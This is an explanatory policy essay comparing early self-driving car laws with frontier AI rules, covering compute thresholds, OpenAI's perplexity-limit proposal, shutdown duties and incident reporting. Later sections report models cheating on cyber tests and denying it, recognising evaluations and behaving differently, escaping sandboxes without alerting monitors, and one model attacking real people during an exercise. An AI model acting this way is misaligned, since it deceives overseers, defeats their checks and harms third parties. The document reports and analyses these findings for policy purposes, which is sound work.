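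The foundation's case was strongest on staffing, where it pointed out that the ratio had no connection to how often cars needed help. As an invented example, suppose each car in a fleet of 900 needs two minutes of remote help every four hours. That is 225 requests and 450 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 7.5 people on average. The draft would have required 300 people, 40 times as many. In a blackout, however, several hundred cars might need help at once, and 300 people could be barely enough. The enacted law is instead designed for peak demand, although communications capacity is of little use without people to take the calls.

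The draft's steering wheel requirement was an equipment rule, and it would have required a part that NHTSA was trying to make optional. The committee noted that the requirement directly conflicted with the SELF DRIVE Act, then before Congress. The enacted version requires a way to move or disable the car and lets the manufacturer choose the controls.

The 10-minute rule was a performance standard, although Reason Foundation listed it among the bill's prescriptive mandates. A company could station its technicians anywhere as long as they arrived in time. Industry opponents objected that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits, so a technician might need an hour to reach a car. By May, according to a California Legislature analysis, the bill allowed 20 minutes and required companies to meet that limit only 90% of the time. The enacted law leaves response times to guidelines.

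SEIU California, a supporter, answered the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the blackout had shown existing rules to be inadequate for the number of cars already on the road. It also mentioned cars that had driven over fire hoses and through police standoffs. This is a good argument for requiring companies to send help, but it doesn't show that help should arrive in 10 minutes rather than 15, or that one person should look after three cars.

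The enacted 30-minute limit is open to the same question. It targets the harm more directly than the arrival rule did, because a technician can arrive promptly and still fail to move the car. A city or county can sue for the penalty, which IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts at up to $10,000. But half an hour is a long time to block a fire engine, and a company has no extra reason under the limit to clear a car in five minutes rather than 29. The Redwood City car, which Senator Cortese's office cited as evidence for the bill, took about 30 minutes to move and might not have broken the rule.

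Better data could help the state choose a better number. SB 1246 requires companies to record how quickly technicians respond and to report the figures every quarter. That duty begins on 1 July 2028, the same day the department's guidelines on response times are due, so the department will have to write the first version without those figures.

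## Which frontier AI rules name a technology, and which name a result?

Most frontier AI laws require a developer to plan for risks, publish the plan and report what goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have taken this approach, which suits "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators have also proposed requiring specific safeguards and banning dangerous models outright, but few of those proposals have become law.

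### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

The closest AI equivalent of Nevada's disengage switch was in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled.

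The duty was prescriptive because it required one particular safeguard, but it let developers choose how to build it. A developer could have complied by cutting power to a data centre or by blocking the model's access to its servers. The duty would not have covered copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that someone had stolen or the developer had published.

The April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would also have required companies that rent out computing power to assess whether a prospective customer intended to deploy a model the bill covered.

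SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, contains no shutdown duty. The idea returned on 18 November 2026, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The protocol requirement would be largely a management-based rule, because each company would write its own protocol, whereas an emergency order would specify exactly what one company must do.

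### Plans and audits

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect their model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds determine which harms companies should plan for, but they are not a performance standard because the law sets no limit on how likely those harms may be.

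GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. A company must follow its framework, whereas firms that wrote plans under Massachusetts's toxic chemicals law did not have to carry them out. But the company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

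Earlier, stricter drafts of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly lists that requirement as deleted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the audits starting in 2028. An auditor can readily check whether a company followed its framework, but judging whether the framework was strict enough is much harder because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

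New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. A company that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as a vehicle manufacturer does under the EU's approval rules. The company commits not to go ahead with a model that fails those criteria.

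### Reporting deadlines

The reporting rules are the most precise. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death.

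A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived on time, but the report's value depends on what companies have to count, as with California's disengagement reports. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

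If a model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's server but nobody is hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped and exploited outside platforms, and it recommends wider reporting.

### Bans and liability

California's SB 1047 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. This ban was a rule about results, and about as broad as the "unreasonable risk" standard that California's DMV applies to self-driving cars. A late version of the bill used the same test to protect employees who reported such a risk.

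New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. The amended act closely follows the wording of California's SB 53, and neither contains such a ban. A California Assembly analysis from summer 2025 described SB 53 as "narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). For example, if an AI agent testing its company's network broke into a hospital's, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer. Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, but it applies only after the harm. The word "unintended" may also exclude attacks that a user asked for. The draft also has a prescriptive part, which would place government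 evaluators inside AI companies.

| Provision | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown, SB 1047 | Prescriptive | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Government evaluators inside companies, SAFE AI Act | Prescriptive | Discussion draft |
| Published framework, SB 53 | Management-based | In force |
| Published framework, RAISE Act | Management-based | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Management-based | In use, but voluntary |
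| Independent audits, Illinois SB 315 | Management-based | Start in 2028 |
| Incident reports within 15 days, SB 53 | Reporting | In force |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, RAISE Act | Reporting | Starts in January 2027 |
| Ban on unreasonable risk, SB 1047 | Result | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Ban on unreasonable risk, RAISE Act | Result | Removed by amendment |
| Liability to third parties, SAFE AI Act | Result | Discussion draft |

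### How the laws decide which models they cover

The most technology-specific part of these laws is the training compute threshold. Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and several of the laws apply only to models that took more than a set number. The table leaves out this threshold because it does not require a developer to do anything.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 uses the same number to define a "frontier model". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

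A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's rules for systemic risk would apply to it, but SB 53 would not.

A switch rule determines what a company must do, whereas a compute threshold determines whether it has to do anything. When a switch rule becomes outdated, companies have to fit a useless part, and they complain, as Google did about steering wheels. An outdated compute threshold can leave dangerous models outside the law, and their developers have no reason to object.

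The rules also count operations differently. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer that trains a small model on a larger model's output may have a higher total in Europe than in California. The executive order did not say which stages to count.

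None of these laws adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. If two training runs use the same chips for the same number of days, the 8-bit run could therefore exceed the threshold while the 16-bit run stays below it.

### How the threshold is ageing

When California passed SB 53, the more likely worry was that it would eventually cover too many companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that more models would cross the threshold as investment grew and computers improved. Earlier that year, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10²⁶ model but that later ones would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

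Better training methods have had the opposite effect. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum post, that figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post pointed out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

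The effect of better methods is easy to work out. If a given level of capability takes *C* operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer can reach that level with *T* operations after

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *g* years.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the number of operations needed to reach that capability falls to a third each year. A developer could build an equally capable model below California's threshold after about 15 months, and below the EU's after about three years and four months. A lower threshold covers models with that capability for longer, but it also covers more harmless models at the start.

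SB 53 covers Anthropic even though most of its models are below the computing threshold, because a company that has trained even one frontier model counts as a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, so a highly capable model below the threshold may not need one. A new company that reached the same capability with less computing might not be covered at all.

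California's revenue test doesn't solve this problem, because it can only shorten the list of companies covered. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators added the revenue test in July 2025, at $100 million, to avoid burdening startups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). They raised it to $500 million that September.

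A spending test could replace the compute threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a test would still cover a rich company that needed less compute, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

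A power to update the threshold would help more. Under the late version of SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the definition of a covered model every year. An early version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power, but legislators replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the legislature can act on them.

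The EU's approach is more flexible. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate an individual model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as one.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for a better definition based on a simple test that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute does well on simplicity and timing but worse on verification. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates of the computing behind the largest models had long been too high. A test of what the model can do would measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run it before the model exists.

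### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model gives a probability *pᵢ* to each correct token in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower figures mean better prediction.

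Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported such limits on 30 November, but did not say where the first should be or who would check compliance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

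A perplexity limit would leave developers free to choose their chips and training methods. It would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold because it measures what the training achieved, so a company could not avoid the limit just by training more efficiently. But it does not measure safety, since two models could have the same perplexity even if one followed instructions reliably and the other tried to evade its monitors.

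Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

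| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss would encourage labs to build smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

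Evidence from models with downloadable weights supports the same conclusion. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that the capability of these models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as that of the most capable ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov was unsure that it would, particularly if a cap pushed labs to focus more on the later stages of training.

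Comparing labs is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss per token of 0.69. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Labs could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, provided that nobody trained on it.

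A lab could also make its score worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to words that make up 1% of the test text. That adds about 0.01 × ln(10⁹), or 0.2, to its loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score about 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, while keeping most of its abilities.

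An auditor would probably notice such a crude trick. Larsen and colleagues still considered perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number. They concluded that a perplexity limit would be good but less effective than other ways of slowing development.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki included "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

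Kaplan would instead combine a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would verify the results. This combination would be harder to game and more closely tied to the risks that worry both companies. But a lab can calculate compute before training and track loss during training, while it would get a full capability score only after building the model.

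## How far does the driving record carry over to frontier AI?

Self-driving cars already come up in arguments about AI policy. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* drew the lesson that real-world results should dictate governance, and speculative fears should not. The history of the early driving laws suggests a narrower argument about how to word a rule:

1. Rules that named components went out of date within a few years.
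2. Those outdated rules were costly.
3. Frontier AI changes faster than cars do.
4. Rules for frontier AI should therefore name results.

### Testing the argument for results

Some equipment rules, including Nevada's switch requirement, went out of date quickly. They relied on a design feature that companies were trying to remove. The recorder requirement has lasted, because investigators want data after a crash no matter who was driving.

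AI proposals can be sorted the same way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a very specific rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method was standard for teaching models to refuse harmful requests, but the chapter cites newer research suggesting that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A rule requiring developers to keep logs of what their AI agents did would survive a change in method, much as the recorder rule did.

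The evidence is mixed on how much equipment rules burden manufacturers. Nevada's switch rule was a very small burden, while the federal pedal rule held Zoox back. Gray Center (2025) argued that slow type approval, in which a government must approve a vehicle before sale, had inhibited self-driving cars in many countries. But governments can require approval under either equipment rules or performance standards. The EU's scheme relies heavily on performance standards, and manufacturers still have to wait for a decision, so some of the delay comes from the approval requirement itself.

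Safety rules can also help an industry grow. In the 1920s, American stunt pilots opposed federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers wanted federal standards because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the manufacturers' urging, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). An estimate of a rule's economic effect should count the customers it attracts as well as the products it delays.

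The claim about speed is the best supported. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then substantially exceeded that trend, as The Decoder reported. If capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months for five years, which is how long Nevada's switch rule lasted, they would grow about 7,000-fold.

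Rapid change is also a problem for performance standards, because the tests they rely on go out of date. A version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, completed all of AISI's cyberattack simulations at the time. Once a model gets full marks on a test, the test can't measure any further ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against heavy-handed early rules based on technological assumptions that may change, and a pass mark on a particular test relies on such an assumption.

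The conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true, because legislators could choose a management-based rule instead. The argument also depends on someone being able to measure the result. Nevada's department admitted in 2012 that it lacked the expertise to write technical safety tests, so it never had the option of requiring a measured safety level instead of a switch. The early laws therefore show how equipment rules fared when regulators knew little, but not how performance standards written by the same officials would have fared.

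### What a performance standard needs

The opposing argument starts from what a performance standard needs: a measurable result, a benchmark for how good is good enough, and a regulator able to judge both. Coglianese argues that performance-based rules can work poorly, and even create new problems, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He thinks regulators should still consider such rules, but compare them with the alternatives, including how they would enforce each one.

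One of his examples in The Regulatory Review is the child-resistant medicine bottle. US regulators set a standard for how well a container resisted children, and companies met it with containers that adults also struggled to open. Many adults then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to also require that adults be able to open the containers. A limit on how often a model helps hackers could fail in the same way, because a developer could meet it by making the model refuse all security questions, including those from staff defending a hospital's network.

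Coglianese also warns that companies may "teach to the test", meeting the letter of a standard but not its purpose. An AI model may do this on its own. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. An honest developer could therefore submit a score that overstates what its model can do.

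The regulator's own access to evidence also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent time inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A government agency could demand the evidence by law but might still struggle to interpret it, and the public could not check the agency's interpretation.

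Supporters of performance standards have partial answers. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to work out the cost of measurement, plan how they will test compliance, and consider large penalties where fraud is likely or would be costly. These steps would deter a company from faking a result, but they would not help an agency that doesn't know what to measure.

But the opposing argument also has a weakness, because a regulator that cannot measure danger cannot tell whether the safeguard it requires reduces that danger. The lack of good measures is a reason to be modest about every kind of rule and to spend money on better measures. The problem is most serious for a single limit on a model's overall risk, since a regulator can time a shutdown or check whether a report arrived without knowing how dangerous the model is.

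### Where driving and frontier AI differ

| Feature | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harm | Crashes are common enough to count | Small incidents are countable, catastrophes are not |
| Worst case | Usually limited to people near the car | Could affect people in many places at once |
| Reversibility | A regulator can order cars off the road | A developer can withdraw its own copies, but not other people's |
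| Human benchmark | A careful and competent driver | None that covers everything a model does |
| Operating limits | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Few, unless the developer restricts access and tools |
| Realism of tests | A car does not suspect that a test is a test | A model may |

Researchers can compare crash rates because crashes happen often. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites Waymo's report of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. No similar comparison exists for the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. If 100 models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on the risk at about 3% per model per year, which no government would call acceptable.

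Smaller AI incidents are easier to count. In a cybersecurity exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. A regulator could still compare models on the same exercise. But a low rate of one harm is weak evidence about the rate of another. A model with no recorded unauthorised actions could still help someone who asked for instructions to make a weapon.

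*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes self-driving cars from its proposed regime and describes AI systems as infinitely scalable and replicable because they are software. That is a good reason to be wary of comparing frontier AI with self-driving cars. Driving software can also be copied, but each copy needs a car, and NHTSA can enforce its cap on Zoox's vehicles because officials can count them. A company with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon.

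IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that language models and driving software make similar guesses based on training data, and that both fail in ways that are hard to predict. It also argues that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly if regulation and industry standards are weak. Cars are probably a good guide to how such failures arise and how companies behave, but not to how far the harm can spread.

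Whether frontier AI is harder to pull back than self-driving cars depends on who holds the model. When California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, the company could comply because it controlled every car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in much the same position. But if the weights have been published or stolen, an order to the developer won't recall the other copies.

A human benchmark is also harder to find for frontier AI than for driving. An expert quoted in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) called for a national test of basic driving skills. A regulator could set a similar test for one use of AI, such as comparing a medical model with a competent doctor, but a general-purpose model has no single human counterpart. For misuse, the more relevant comparison is between an attacker with the model and one without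 it, because the question is how much easier the model makes the attack.

A general-purpose model also has no equivalent of an operational design domain by default. A developer can create one by limiting who uses the model and which tools it can reach. AISI did this for its own tests after the Mythos 5 incident by tightening internet access and monitoring runs in real time. After release, though, customers constantly connect a model to new tools, so the set of situations it works in can grow without any change to the model, whereas a robotaxi company has to choose to drive in a new city.

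### Tests that a model may recognise

A car brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, unless someone has programmed it to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests, using software that recognised when a test was under way. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, describes how several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In separate work, AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's evaluation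 scenarios from records of real use. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluation to nearly the US level within months.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found strong internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% or less in the earlier models the company listed. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

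Two pieces of work from November 2026 suggest that it can do either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The test took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice warned that it was tentative.

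OpenAI researchers found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted them substantially in the other.

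This uncertainty is worse for a performance standard than a consistent bias would be. If every test overstated safety by a similar amount, a regulator could compensate by setting a stricter limit. But if a law allowed cheating in no more than 10% of test runs, peralice's figures suggest that Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra line in the prompt and fail without it.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people through software they relied on. In simulated versions of the exercise, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper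 recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Under a legal standard that followed this recommendation, a developer could not excuse a failed test by arguing that the model had recognised it as a test.

Regulators could rely less on tests and more on monitoring models in use, but monitoring is getting harder too. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with safeguards off. Monitoring is still useful, since the monitor caught nearly all the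 escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

More realistic tests would give models fewer clues, but they also carry risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had allowed internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the agents acted against real people, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. Uber faced the same trade-off in Tempe, where public roads made its tests realistic but one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

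### Broad principles or fixed limits

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The rules would probably become more specific as good practice became clearer. Some rules, such as those on which categories of information developers must report, could be specific from the start.

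Their case depends on several stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. They also admit that one assumption, that developers' interests differ from the public's, is ambiguous. It could mean that companies cannot be trusted with broad principles, or that they would game specific rules.

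Because "acceptable" has no number attached, the broad principle is closer to the "unreasonable risk" test that California's DMV applies to cars than to a performance standard. The department's experience partly supports the plan. It acted against failures that no detailed rule covered, and later gained more specific rules and penalties. But it acted only after Cruise's and Waymo's cars had caused trouble on the road. Schuett and colleagues would try to catch problems earlier by requiring safety cases before release and perhaps placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

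Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about supervision after the fact. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, they examined UK regulation of online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act. They concluded that such supervision becomes ineffective for managing risk when companies use autonomous AI, partly because the regulated company may not understand or control the system, since its suppliers hold much of the knowledge. This conflicts with R Street's preference for waiting for real-world results. Waiting is reasonable if the first failures are small and informative, as most of Waymo's were, but reckless if the first clear result could be a catastrophe.

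Fixed limits appeal to people who worry about that. OpenAI's proposed limits would apply before anyone was harmed, and a developer would know in advance where it had to stop. Waymo did not know this before its freeway ban. Even Kaplan, who criticised basing a limit on loss, agreed that AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight.

But the number in a fixed limit usually measures something other than danger. Schuett and colleagues describe training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. backslashN raised a practical worry about relying on compute for more than this. International agreements that verify compute depend on inspectors being able to monitor every cluster of chips large enough to build a dangerous model, and inspectors may not manage this if frontier models need much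 less computing than people thought. A fixed limit is therefore most convincing as a trigger for scrutiny, or as a temporary stop while better measures are developed.

### A duty to stop the model

The table shows four ways a legislature could write a rule that a developer must be able to stop its model. The numbers are invented.

| Form | Possible wording | What an inspector could verify | What would make it obsolete |
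|---|---|---|---|
| Named equipment | Every data centre that runs the model must have a switch that cuts power to its chips | The switch is there and works | Copies running on customers' own hardware |
| Timed function | The developer must stop every copy it controls within 10 minutes of an order | The time taken in a surprise drill | Agents that can do serious damage in less than 10 minutes |
| Measured result | The developer must stop the model before it causes damage in 99% of staged emergencies | The test results | Models that recognise the staging, or a new kind of emergency |
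| Management duty | The developer must write, rehearse and update a shutdown plan | The plan and the rehearsal records | Very little, though the plan itself can go out of date |

The power switch is the easiest to inspect and the least useful. Using it would stop other customers' work in the same building, and a developer that rents computing from several companies might not be able to install it. Requiring one could also repeat Nevada's mistake, because the switch depends on one way of running the model.

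The measured result comes closest to the aim. To show a 99% success rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 staged emergencies without a failure, which is feasible for software. But if the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, even 3,000 successes might not predict what it would do in a real emergency. Data from ordinary work could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees its AI agents and can intervene in what they do. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company.

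The management duty would last the longest, but an inspector with little technical knowledge could easily approve a bad plan. Schuett and colleagues mention "readiness to rapidly de-deploy a model" as one possible defence against misuse. They would leave the details of such defences fairly open because the best methods will change.

The timed function is probably the best of the four on its own. An inspector needs only a clock and a reliable list of the running copies, and the developer can choose any method. The number of minutes still matters a great deal, because 10,000 copies that each take one action a second would take 6 million actions in 10 minutes.

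To avoid the ambiguity in California's geofence rule, an AI rule should also state that the clock runs from the order until the last copy stops. It should cover work the model leaves unfinished, because an agent that stops halfway through updating a hospital's software could cause harm, like a driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine. Adding a management duty would help, because the developer could plan how to hand over unfinished work and would have to keep the list of copies up to date.

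### Expiry dates, updating and staged permission

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless someone renews it. If the federal brake standard had come up for renewal every four years from 1995, NHTSA would have had to reconsider the pedal requirement in 2015, the year after Google unveiled its prototype. But the stopping distances would also have lapsed if nobody had renewed them in time. It would be safer to put the expiry date only on the requirement for a named part and keep the duty that part serves in force. Otherwise a company could escape a rule it dislikes by delaying its renewal.

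Expiry dates can also come too late for AI. In the earlier example, better training methods brought the compute needed for a dangerous capability below California's threshold after about 15 months. A threshold that expired after two years would miss such models for the remaining nine months.

Rules can be updated faster, at least in principle, when the legislature sets the duty and an agency adjusts the details, as the European Commission can do with its compute threshold. Nevada did the opposite in 2017, when it barred its department from adding requirements. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* presents American car safety regulation as an example of governance that can adapt as technology evolves. The pedal rule is a counterexample, because NHTSA has had the power to change it all along and still has not finished.

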